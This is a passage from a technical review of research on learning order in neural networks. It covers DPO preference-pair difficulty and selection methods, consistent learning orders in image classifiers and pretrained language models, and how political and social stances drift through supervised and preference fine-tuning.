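For each of the four models, the correlation between average learned step and average validation loss was between 0.92 and 0.93. The substitute clearly works for ranking pairs by difficulty. But these figures do not measure how well two runs agree, because averaging removes much of the noise in individual runs. Suppose both measures track the same difficulty and each run adds its own independent noise. A correlation of $R$ between averages over ten runs then corresponds to a correlation between single runs of

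$$r = \frac{R}{10 - 9R}.$$

With $R = 0.93$, $r$ is only about 0.57. The actual agreement between single runs could be much higher, but we can't infer that from the 0.93.

The close match between the two measures also raises a question about what the learned step captures. Both come from the same curve, the pair's margin over the course of training. The learned step records when the curve passes 0.4 for good, and the validation loss depends on where the curve ends. Suppose every margin grew along a curve of the same shape, $m_i(t) = s_i f(t)$, where $f$ rises from 0 to 1 and $s_i$ is the final margin of pair $i$. Pairs with larger final margins would then always cross the threshold sooner:

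| Final margin $s_i$ | Share of its growth completed at the threshold | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 20% | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | never reaches it | 0.55 |

As in the single-layer network, the pairs get different learned steps even though the model learns them all at the same relative pace. Ranking the pairs by learned step also gives exactly the same order as ranking them by final loss. A correlation of 0.93 is close to what this simple account predicts. The order that Gao and colleagues found may therefore mostly reflect how strong each preference becomes, with few preferences that are absent early and appear later. That would help developers because, if margins grow in proportion, the pairs rank the same way at an early checkpoint as in the finished model, long before most of them pass the threshold.

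### Does the order carry over to other models?

Gao and colleagues also report similar orders across their four models, which came from different families and were at different stages of training. Two further experiments suggest that this agreement is real but incomplete.

In the first, they compared three sizes of Qwen-2.5, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Pairs that were easy for a smaller model were usually easy for a larger one, and pairs that were hard for a larger model were usually hard for a smaller one. Some of this overlap is expected by chance, because they counted 81.3% of all pairs as easy for the 14B model.

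The other experiment better shows how useful one model's difficulty ranking is for training another. Gao and colleagues trained a 7B model on pairs sorted by difficulty, using either its own scores or those from a 3B model. The 3B model's scores helped moderately, but the 7B model's own scores worked somewhat better. A small model can therefore roughly predict which pairs a larger one will find hard. Both models belong to the same family, so the result provides little evidence about whether one company's model could do this for another's.

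### What happens when models train on the hardest pairs

After ranking the pairs, Gao and colleagues tested whether the hard ones were worth training on. They used four SFT models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets, UltraFeedback and the smaller Argilla-7k, which has about 7,000 pairs. They trained each model in three ways, with three seeds for each: on all the data in random order, on all the data from easy to hard, and on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. A separate reward model compared the trained models' answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's.

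Training on the hard pairs lowered the win rate, by 9.4% overall on UltraFeedback. Leaving them out helped, but sorting the easy pairs gave much the same performance as shuffling them. Presentation order also made little difference to the image classifiers that Wu and colleagues trained.

The decline may occur because the hard pairs have the wrong answer marked as better. Gao and colleagues tested this by swapping the labels on the hardest 40% of Argilla-7k, and the decline still occurred. This rules out the possibility that most of those labels were wrong, but a large minority could still be. Swapping can help only if more than half of the labels are wrong to begin with; if 30% were wrong, for example, swapping them all would make 70% wrong. Gao and colleagues say that two of the three hardest pairs they print are mislabelled.

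They tested two other explanations. The first was that a model trained only on hard pairs late in the run might forget what it learned from the easy ones, but mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch did not help. The second was that the learning rate might have been badly chosen, but raising or lowering it neither removed nor delayed the decline. The learning-rate result also counts against the idea that any model deteriorates once training has moved it far enough from its starting point. If that were true, a lower rate should have delayed the decline, because it moves the weights more slowly.

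Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs are beyond the model's capacity. If so, a larger model should be able to use more of them. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5 on Argilla-7k, ten runs per size, with the pairs sorted from easy to hard, and fitted a parabola to each size's win rate as a function of the share of data used. The fitted curve peaked at 64% of the data for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. The trend supports their account, although three sizes from one family are a small sample and a parabola locates a peak only approximately. It also suggests one way an order could be stable and still depend on the model, with larger models getting further down roughly the same list.

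Selective DPO applies this finding by keeping only the pairs with the lowest validation loss and presenting them from easy to hard. With half of UltraFeedback, it gave Mistral-7B a win rate of 28.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a common test of chat answers, compared with 12.5% for ordinary DPO. For Llama-3-8B, the win rate was 25.3%, compared with 15.5% for ordinary DPO.

### The dispute over difficult pairs

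In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue against discarding the hard pairs, though they agree that DPO handles them badly. When they divided UltraFeedback into three levels of difficulty and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each, performance fell as the pairs got harder. They attribute this to likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of the preferred answer as well as the rejected one. This can happen because the loss depends only on how probable the two answers are relative to each other, and it is more likely when the answers are very similar.

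Their solution, MixDPO, first trains the model with DPO on the easier pairs, sorted from easy to hard. It then switches to SFT on the preferred answers from the 7,387 hardest pairs, which simply raises the probability of those answers. Pang and colleagues compared MixDPO with ordinary DPO and Selective DPO. The table shows their AlpacaEval 2 results beside those Gao and colleagues reported in 2025. The length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

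| Win rate (%) | DPO, 2025 | Selective DPO, 2025 | DPO, 2026 | Selective DPO, 2026 | MixDPO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, raw | 15.5 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 30.4 | 36.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | 18.2 | 24.9 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 14.4 |
| Mistral-7B, raw | 12.5 | 28.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| Mistral-7B, length-controlled | 15.1 | 27.1 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.7 |

The 2026 tests used GPT-4.1 as the judge, so the absolute numbers are not comparable across the two years, and comparisons within each year are more informative. In the 2026 tests, Selective DPO nearly doubled Llama's raw win rate but did slightly worse than ordinary DPO after correcting for answer length. Much of its raw advantage there seems to have come from longer answers, a tendency Gao and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. In their own tests, though, the advantage remained after the correction.

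On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, MixDPO scored 16.6% with Llama-3-8B, below ordinary DPO at 20.4% and Selective DPO at 20.5%. Its performance also depended heavily on how many pairs counted as hard. When Pang and colleagues raised the share of pairs that received SFT from about a tenth of the data to about half, the raw win rate fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, well below the 10.2% of the model before any preference training. Their results support using a small number of difficult pairs with a different objective, but not using all of them.

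The two groups also define "difficult" differently, so they are largely arguing about different pairs. Gao and colleagues call a pair difficult if models trained on other pairs still get it wrong. Pang and colleagues call it difficult if the two answers received similar ratings when the dataset was built. A pair can easily meet the first definition but not the second. For example, a correct sum and an incorrect one might get very different ratings even though a small model cannot tell them apart. Gao and colleagues checked several possible predictors of validation loss, including the difference between GPT-4's ratings of the two answers, and found that the distributions of this difference for easy, medium and hard pairs overlapped heavily.

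Pang and colleagues found that sorting all the pairs from easy to hard worked better than a random order, whereas Gao and colleagues found that sorting made little difference among the easy pairs. Sorting may help mainly by keeping the hard pairs out of early training, which would explain both results.

Researchers disagree about whether to discard hard pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps because they are the most challenging, which is nearly the opposite of what Selective DPO does. With 10% of the data, this method beat five other selection methods. If "smallest" means closest to zero, the method would keep pairs that the model is unsure about and leave out those it confidently ranks the wrong way round, which have the highest validation losses. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples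 Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues describe the findings as contradictory, with some studies favouring large reward gaps and others small ones.

The dispute over which pairs a developer should train on doesn't undermine the finding that repeated runs learn pairs in a similar order, because a hard pair can be learned late in every run whether or not it is useful. But "the order of difficulty" has no single meaning, since rankings based on ratings, reward gaps and learned steps can differ. Only the learned step directly measures when a model learned a pair.

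### A learned pair can still be ranked the wrong way round

A pair's margin can pass 0.4 while the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out when this happens and measured how common it is. They define a model's ranking accuracy as the share of pairs it ranks correctly, meaning that it gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one.

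Let $c$ be the starting model's log-probability for the rejected answer minus its log-probability for the preferred one, so that a positive $c$ means the starting model has the pair the wrong way round. The margin can then be written as

$$m_\theta = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)} + c\right].$$

The logarithm is zero when the two answers are equally likely. The ranking is therefore correct exactly when $m_\theta \ge \beta c$, or, in terms of the loss, when the loss on the pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The worse the starting model's mistake, the lower the loss has to go:

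| $c$ | $\beta$ | Margin needed | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.007 |

Gao and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.01 in their main experiments. At that value, a margin of 0.4 is enough to correct any pair with $c$ up to 40, but with $\beta$ at 0.1, it is enough only for pairs with $c$ up to 4. The same margin can therefore correct a pair in one experiment but not in another.

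Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, with three seeds each. They followed 1,000 training pairs, sorting them by whether the model ranked them correctly before and after training. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily, but mostly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly. At the point of lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the model ranked wrongly at the start, a failure that poor generalisation can't explain because the model had trained on those pairs.

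Several well-known, publicly available chat models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern, with ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets. On one dataset, four such models scored between 40% and 42%, which is worse than guessing. This is partly because preferred answers tend to be longer. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its word fragments, so longer answers are less likely. When Chen and colleagues corrected for length, the same four models scored 53% or 54%.

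These results show that a model can learn a pair without correcting it, but they don't show that DPO leaves behaviour unchanged. When a model writes its own answers, it would almost never reproduce either of the two long answers in a training pair word for word. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured Pythia's win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to a baseline, during one pass through the data. At first, the win rate and the ranking accuracy rose together. Later, the ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test pairs was still improving.

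Progress on the pairs was a reasonable sign of better answers only early in that run. Learned steps are based only on the margin, so they cannot be used to detect this change. A developer who wants to know when behaviour changed also has to sample answers from the checkpoints.

### What the models learn early and late

The examples printed by Gao and colleagues give some idea of the order. The easiest pairs have baby-talk answers and depend on tone. The pairs about 60% of the way up the difficulty ranking, near the point where more data starts to hurt, require skills. Examples include adding 62,944,725 to a 15-digit number, translating from Japanese into Filipino, and working out whether cheerleaders at a sporting event could be lying down in a locker room. The wrongly labelled pairs are at the top of the ranking. In one, the user asks only for punctuation, but the preferred answer adds a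 long description of the Alaskan coast.

Even if every run followed the same order, from tone to skill to bad labels, that order might contain no information about values. Honesty, for example, might be at stake in both an easy pair, where one answer invents a source, and a hard pair, where the false claim is subtle. Gao and colleagues did not group their pairs by value, so their learned steps cannot show whether models acquire honesty before, say, a willingness to refuse dangerous requests.

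Their tests of finished models do show that the easy and hard halves have different effects. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and only 14.5% after Selective DPO. Adding back the next-easiest 10% of pairs raised the Selective DPO score to 28.6%. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and Gemma-2-9B showed almost no difference between the two methods. Still, they partly attribute Mistral's drop to the removal of hard pairs, which often involve mathematics.

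The closest they come to testing a value is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions:

| TruthfulQA score (%) | After SFT | After DPO on all pairs | After Selective DPO on the easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.1 | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.7 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.3 | 53.5 | 51.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.0 | 57.0 | 54.7 |

All four models got most or all of the improvement from the easy half alone. This makes it plausible that models become more truthful early in preference training, when they learn mainly from easy pairs. But these are scores for finished models, and TruthfulQA partly tests knowledge. To test this, researchers could sort held-out pairs by the value at stake, match them for length and tone, and check whether models learn the groups in the same order in every run.

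## Learning order in image classifiers and in pretraining

Networks also learn in a consistent order outside the preference training that Gao and colleagues studied. Researchers first found this in image classifiers, and later in language models during pretraining. Those networks started from different random weights, so a shared pretrained model can't explain their common order, as it might in fine-tuning. The shared order disappears on a few datasets, and these exceptions are some of the best evidence about its cause.

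### Image classifiers that get the same pictures right

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained many copies of the same network on the same images and, at several points in training, measured the share of copies that classified each image correctly. Each copy had its own random starting weights and saw the images in its own random order. Suppose the copies get 60% of the images right on average. If they learn independently, about 60% of the copies will get a typical image right. If they all learn the images in the same order, every copy will get the same 60% right.

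The results were close to the second pattern. For 27 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the share was near 0 or near 1 for most images from the first few passes through the data until the end. As training went on, images moved from near 0 to near 1, and the networks rarely forgot an image they had learned. The copies also tended to give the same wrong labels. The same pattern appeared in networks that sorted programming questions by language, and in copies trained on different images from the same source.

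Averaging an image's share over all of training gives a score for how early the networks learn it. The scores from two groups of 13 ResNet-50s had a correlation of 0.99. ResNet-50's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with DenseNet's and 0.87 with AlexNet's. Averaging hides the noise in single runs, so the split into shares near 0 and near 1 is better evidence than these correlations that individual runs agree. AlexNet had an error rate of 45%, compared with 24% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn and then continued to harder ones, much as larger Qwen models could use more of the difficult preference pairs.

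### Where the shared order disappears

Hacohen and colleagues also looked for data that networks would learn in no consistent order, and found three cases. One task was to sort striped patches into 12 classes by colour and angle. Another was to separate two clouds of random points whose centres were a tenth of a standard deviation apart in each of 3,072 dimensions. The third was to memorise randomly labelled photographs of small mammals. The networks learned all three training sets, but during training different copies got different examples right.

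Gradient descent therefore doesn't produce a shared order on every dataset. The data alone doesn't determine the order either. AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple classifiers, learned ordinary photographs in an order that correlated only 0.35 with the networks' order. When AdaBoost used the internal features of a pretrained network instead of raw pixels, it became much more accurate, but the correlation fell to 0.05. The shared order must come from how neural networks respond to some structure in natural data.

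Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, identified part of that structure. Principal components are the directions in which a dataset varies, ranked from the most variation to the least. A wide linear network, even a deep one, behaves much like a network with a single layer. Along direction $j$, the share of the distance to the best solution that it has covered after $t$ steps is

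$$1-(1-\mu d_j)^t,$$

where $\mu$ sets the step size and $d_j$ measures how much the data vary in that direction. If $\mu d_j$ is 0.1, the network covers 90% of the distance in about 22 steps. If it is 0.001, that takes about 2,300. The single-layer network in the theory of Saxe and colleagues learned everything at the same relative pace because their analysis assumed uncorrelated inputs, which makes all the $d_j$ equal.

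The clouds of random points also varied equally in every direction, so networks would not learn any one direction sooner than the others. Hacohen and Weinshall tested this explanation by rescaling real photographs so that they too varied equally in every direction. In linear networks, agreement about the order collapsed. In VGG-19, an ordinary deep network, it fell much less overall, but by about half among the 20% of images that the networks learned first. Unequal variation in the inputs therefore explains a good part of the early order in deep networks, and less of the later order.

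### Grammar, and a change in the mixture

Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) extended the finding to language models in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*. They tested whether models gave a correct sentence a higher probability than a faulty one, using 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. After 10,000 training steps, four small GPT-2 models with different starting weights were still poor language models, but the contrasts that were easy for each were closely similar. A larger GPT-2's scores across the contrasts also correlated with theirs at above 0.9 when the checkpoints compared had equal overall quality. A model's average score roughly predicted which contrasts it had mastered.

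Changing the training text, for example from Wikipedia and books to film subtitles, reduced the agreement more than changing the starting weights did, though the effect shrank as training continued. Choshen and colleagues also tested models that predict words by counting short word sequences. Even with the same average score, these models and the neural models had different strengths, so here too the order depended on the type of learner.

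Wang and colleagues changed the mixture of training data more deliberately, on a synthetic task with ten levels of difficulty. One model trained on equal amounts of every level. The other trained on amounts inversely proportional to the square of the level, so the hardest level made up well under 1% of its data instead of 10%. Over the 5,955 test examples that both models learned, their learning orders had a correlation of 0.87. Leaving out examples that a model never learned keeps ties for last place from inflating this figure. However, much of the correlation could come from the large differences between levels, and the models agreed less about the examples they learned late. The study also didn't test a mixture made up mostly of hard examples, which would have been a more severe test.

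### Ninety-one skills in nine language models

Liu and colleagues tested skills that people would recognise in nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 pretraining checkpoints each. Of their 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as copying a word, and 38 were composite, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a task as learned when a model reached 80% accuracy. The correlation between two models' learning orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs. Some of these pairs included a tenth model, Pythia-2.8B. Copying came early in every model, followed by changes of case, then plurals and verb forms, then translation, with multi-step arithmetic and many composite tasks near the end.

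Composite tasks came after both of their parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in 3. If the order were random, the composite would come last only a third of the time. But 14 of the 38 composites involve spelling something backwards, and models usually scored zero on these throughout training, which automatically ranks them last. All three cases where the composite came before both parts involved finding a first letter. This may be because the simple version of that task uses a whole sentence, while the composites use a single word.

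The agreement between models depends on the threshold being absolute, and the drop under a relative threshold tends to be larger between models of different strength:

| Models compared | Correlation at 50% accuracy | Correlation at half of own best score |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-410M | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2 13B | 0.72 | 0.09 |

Under relative thresholds, weak models count as having learned tasks they still can't do, and small test sets make this worse. Several tasks have only 10 or 20 questions, so a model whose best score is 2 out of 20 passes its relative threshold with one correct answer.

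Absolute thresholds have the same weakness here as in preference training. Two models could have the same order because they end up with high scores on the same tasks, even if all their scores rise at the same relative pace. The results are good evidence that the same skills become usable first in different models, but much weaker evidence that each skill makes most of its progress at the same stage in every model.

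### Predicting the curve of an untested task

Liu and colleagues also tried to use a model's internal states to predict how its accuracy on a task would change during training. For each task, they averaged these states over prompts that the model answered correctly to get a single vector. They then left out one composite task at a time and predicted its accuracy curve from the curves of the other tasks, relying most on tasks with similar vectors. The average $R^2$ was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model.

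This $R^2$ is a squared correlation, so it measures whether a predicted curve has the right shape but not the right height. Many of the curves have similar shapes because they rise during training. When Liu and colleagues based the predictions on simple tasks alone, the $R^2$ for OLMo-2 13B rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, while the average error more than doubled, from 10 to 24 percentage points.

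The method also can't forecast what a half-trained model will do next. It needs a model that already answers some of the prompts correctly, and its prediction for each training step uses the other tasks' scores at that same step. It could still save a developer from testing every task at every checkpoint.

### Ten seeds of the same model

The models in Liu and colleagues' study differ in size, and the families differ in design and training data. To isolate the effect of the random seed, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, assembled ten pretraining runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differ only in their starting weights and the make-up of their batches.

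Nearly all the runs went through the same phases. Accuracy began to rise above chance around step 1,000. By about step 10,000, the models' internal states contained most of the linguistic information, such as parts of speech, that they would ever contain. The models then settled on their final answers over the rest of the 143,000 steps.

Runs in the same phase still gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on individual multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5. If the models choose each of four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer to about 63% of the questions. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect the early peak occurs because all the models begin with the same wrong default answer. High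 agreement between early checkpoints may therefore mean only that the models haven't learned much yet.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found a similar pattern in the same models' predictions of the next word fragment (*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*). The runs became more alike until about step 256, when they were mostly reproducing overall word frequencies. They then grew apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, even though every run was improving. Runs of the larger models slowly converged again, but runs of the smallest never did. On rare words, the runs ended up less alike than they were before training.

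Separate runs look almost identical by another measure. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained 18 models of three different designs on the same text. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities that any two models gave to words had a correlation of at least 0.93. The two findings are compatible because, as Fehlauer and colleagues point out, two models that rank words identically could have a correlation near 1 even if one is much more confident than the other.

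Two of the 50 Pythia runs, both with 410 million parameters, were outliers whose loss spiked and whose scores suddenly dropped. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights to sort each run's checkpoints into five states. Normal runs moved through the states in sequence, while the two outliers fell back into earlier ones. Although the outliers left the normal path long before their scores fell, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

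### From skills to values

These results make it likely that fine-tuning runs on the same data will learn values in at least roughly the same order, especially since they start from the same weights. The order should be clearest when a few patterns dominate the data, as tone seems to dominate the easiest pairs in UltraFeedback. If a dataset taught several values with equally strong signals, it might be more like the clouds of random points, and the seed could determine which value the model learned first.

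The comparison with skills is weaker for values themselves, because skills have right answers. The French for "hello" is much the same in any large body of text, so models trained on different text move towards the same answer. Nothing similar determines whether a model should support stricter immigration rules, and a developer could train the model to take the opposite position by reversing every label on that topic.

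Skills also build on one another, which fixes part of the order. A model that can't form "running" from "run" is unlikely to produce "RUNNING". Some values also depend on skills, since a model has to recognise a dangerous request before it can reliably decline it. But a model may already have that skill from pretraining, and there is no comparable reason for it to learn honesty before kindness. If models do learn those two in a fixed order, the cause is probably the data or the starting model, and changing either could change the order.

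One trait measured in the Pythia runs, gender bias, is closer to a value than to a skill. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models began to learn grammatical gender, and at about the same time they developed a strong preference for words that refer to men. Scores on the gender bias tests varied widely between seeds, which Van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. If they are right, models could acquire values in the same order even though the available tests have trouble detecting it.

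## Values traced through the checkpoints of post-training

The bias scores from the Pythia runs cover only pretraining, but a released assistant goes through several more stages. Researchers can follow a value through those stages by asking checkpoints from each stage the same questions. Several studies that do this find that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes a model quickly and that later stages change it less. However, ordinary preference data is a weak test of how much later stages can change a model, and some traits appear late.

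### Drift magnitude and drift time

Bhatia and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of this kind. They trained four pretrained models (Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen-3 with 4 and 8 billion) on two SFT datasets. WildChat has about 256,000 training examples from real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. Alpaca has about 47,000 synthetic instructions with answers. They tested every saved checkpoint on their 550 questions, adapted from prompts written by people in 75 countries.

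They describe each change with two numbers. If $v_t(s)$ is the average probability of stance $s$ on a topic at checkpoint $t$, the drift magnitude over a training stage is

$$M_s = v_{\text{end}}(s) - v_{\text{start}}(s).$$

The drift time is $\eta_{\text{ext}}/\eta_{\text{total}}$, where $\eta_{\text{total}}$ is the number of steps in the stage and $\eta_{\text{ext}}$ is the number of steps the stance takes to come within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point.

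When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, its neutral stance on immigration had a drift magnitude of 0.38 and a drift time of 0.09. A model that began with an average neutral probability of 0.35, for example, would have ended at 0.73. The run lasted about 6,000 steps, so a drift time of 0.09 is roughly 540 steps. The checkpoints were 500 steps apart, so the stance had reached its peak by about the first checkpoint after the start. The change might have taken 50 steps or 500. If several topics all settle before the first checkpoint, the study can't show which settled first.

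The same model developed a different stance when it trained on Alpaca. Its probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by only 0.01, while its probability of a supportive one rose by 0.15. These results match the training data, since Bhatia and colleagues classified 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive. The pretrained model therefore doesn't determine the stance by itself, and a dataset that developers chose to teach general helpfulness can set it within a few hundred steps.

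Some of this early change may be models learning to decline to answer. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A model that learns to avoid the subject of immigration gets the same neutral score as one that learns to weigh both sides.

### Why ordinary preference data moved values so little

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues continued training on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with three algorithms. One was DPO. Another was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses the older approach with a separate reward model. The third, simple preference optimisation (SimPO), drops the starting model from the loss:

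$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,a_\theta(y_w) - a_\theta(y_l)\,] - \gamma\big)\right].$$

Here $a_\theta(y)$ is the log-probability of answer $y$ divided by its length in word fragments, and $\gamma$ is how far ahead the preferred answer should be.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation on these datasets causes "minimal to no value drift". Their figures for UltraFeedback support this better for DPO than for the other two algorithms:

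| Change in support | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Climate change action | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Alpaca raised support for immigration by 0.15, which Bhatia and colleagues count as a value that SFT gave the model. SimPO's gain on climate was larger, at 0.27.

They attribute the small drifts to the low value gap in the data. The value gap is the distance between the stance probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers in a pair. If the preferred answer scores 0.6 support, 0.3 neutral and 0.1 oppose, and the rejected one scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the gap is about 0.14. Two answers that clearly take opposite sides have a gap of 1.41. Most pairs in both datasets had a gap near zero and differed mainly in length, tone or style, so they provided little training signal to change a model's stance.

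The drift times in these runs were also mostly short, which Bhatia and colleagues take to mean that the small changes happened early. This inference is weak because when a stance hardly moves, almost every checkpoint is within the confidence interval of its highest point, so random variation determines the drift time. In later runs with PPO, for example, support for immigration and for the death penalty both changed by 0.00, but their drift times were 0.34 and 1.00.

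### Training on answers that take opposite sides

To find out whether the data or the algorithms were responsible, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large value gap. They took 9,453 prompts from the two preference datasets and, for each, had another model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. They then trained one version of each model with the supporting answers marked as preferred and another with the labels reversed.

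The table shows how far Llama-3-3B, after SFT on WildChat, moved towards the stance that each version rewarded.

| Topic | PPO, support | DPO, support | SimPO, support | PPO, oppose | DPO, oppose | SimPO, oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Abortion | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate change action | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
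| Death penalty | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.81 | −0.01 |

DPO changed the model's stances sharply, so SFT had not made them permanent. Opposition to abortion rose by 0.90, leaving the model opposed in nearly every answer. On climate, support fell by 0.40 while opposition rose by 0.57, so the model shifted from support to opposition, not just away from neutrality.

Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of DPO more cautiously, saying that it amplifies stances the model already has and only partly shifts the model towards stances it lacks. Their example is the 0.46 for immigration, which they label as support in the main text, although according to the appendix it is the rise in opposition. Across all 11 topics, their description fits Qwen3-4B, which moved an average of 0.44 towards support and 0.23 towards opposition, but not Llama-3-3B, which moved 0.42 towards support and 0.49 towards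 opposition.

Part of the asymmetry, where it occurs, may come from measuring drift as a change in probability. If training multiplies the odds of a stance by ten, a stance that started at 0.30 rises to 0.81, but one that started at 0.02 reaches only 0.17. The same amount of learning produces a much smaller drift for the rare stance.

The comparison between algorithms is also hard to interpret because DPO's learning rate was 20 times as high as PPO's and SimPO's. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for straying from the starting model, and SimPO's to its target margin. But changing the target margin made little difference to SimPO's drift, which suggests that something else, perhaps the learning rate, kept the drift small.

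PPO's small effect also depended on the earlier SFT. In the models trained on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54 and to climate action by 0.42, more than DPO did (0.31 and 0.11). The appendix gives identical drift magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models in every cell, so at least one set must be wrong and the figures need checking. But if either set is right, PPO does not reliably preserve the values that SFT established.

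### The effect of β

Bhatia and colleagues also state that a smaller $\beta$ keeps a DPO model closer to its starting point. The usual reading is the opposite, that a smaller $\beta$ allows a larger change, because the log-probability gap between the two answers must shift further to reach the same margin. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) follows the usual reading and reports $1/\beta$, so larger numbers mean stronger pressure from the preferences.

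They do report an experiment that supports their version. One possible explanation for the result is that $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient, so a larger $\beta$ could move the model faster at the start of a short run. However, optimisers such as Adam cancel much of this effect by rescaling the updates. Until someone repeats the experiment with longer runs, developers don't have good reason to expect that lowering $\beta$ will protect a model's existing values.

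### Do different topics move in the same order?

Bhatia and colleagues report no repeated runs with new seeds, so they can't show whether one model would acquire values in the same order each time. Their appendix does allow a rough comparison of Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B, both trained on the same SFT data and with the same DPO training towards support.

The ranking of topics by drift magnitude is fairly similar in the two models. Abortion and economic policy have the largest drifts in both, racism has the smallest, and the rank correlation across the 11 topics is 0.82. Drift times are much less similar, with a correlation of 0.46. This falls to 0.24 without racism, on which neither model's support changed by more than 0.09. Two unrelated orderings of ten topics would have a correlation at least that high about a quarter of the time.

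The models may still learn values in the same order. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps in runs of nearly 900 steps, and the 11 topics share only four distinct drift times in each model. With so many ties, a real order could easily go undetected. To find it, researchers would need checkpoints every few steps and several seeds per model.

The classification of stances is another source of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 25,000 of the answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of them, but both graders could misinterpret a topic in the same way. Training Llama-3-3B to oppose racism raised its measured support for racism by 0.18, slightly more than it raised its measured opposition. The graders may have counted answers that support racial equality as supporting the topic. "Family and relationship values" has a similar problem, because a defence of the traditional family sounds like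 support for family values, but the training data counts it as opposition.

### Later stages with conflicting data

Bhatia and colleagues reversed the labels in a single preference stage. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses 297 checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B from two- and three-stage paths to study the model's preference between the US political parties. Each path begins with SFT on Republican answers, Democratic answers or an equal mixture. SFT could set this preference almost completely, as the resulting models scored 0.00, 0.98 and 0.51 respectively on a scale from Republican to Democratic.

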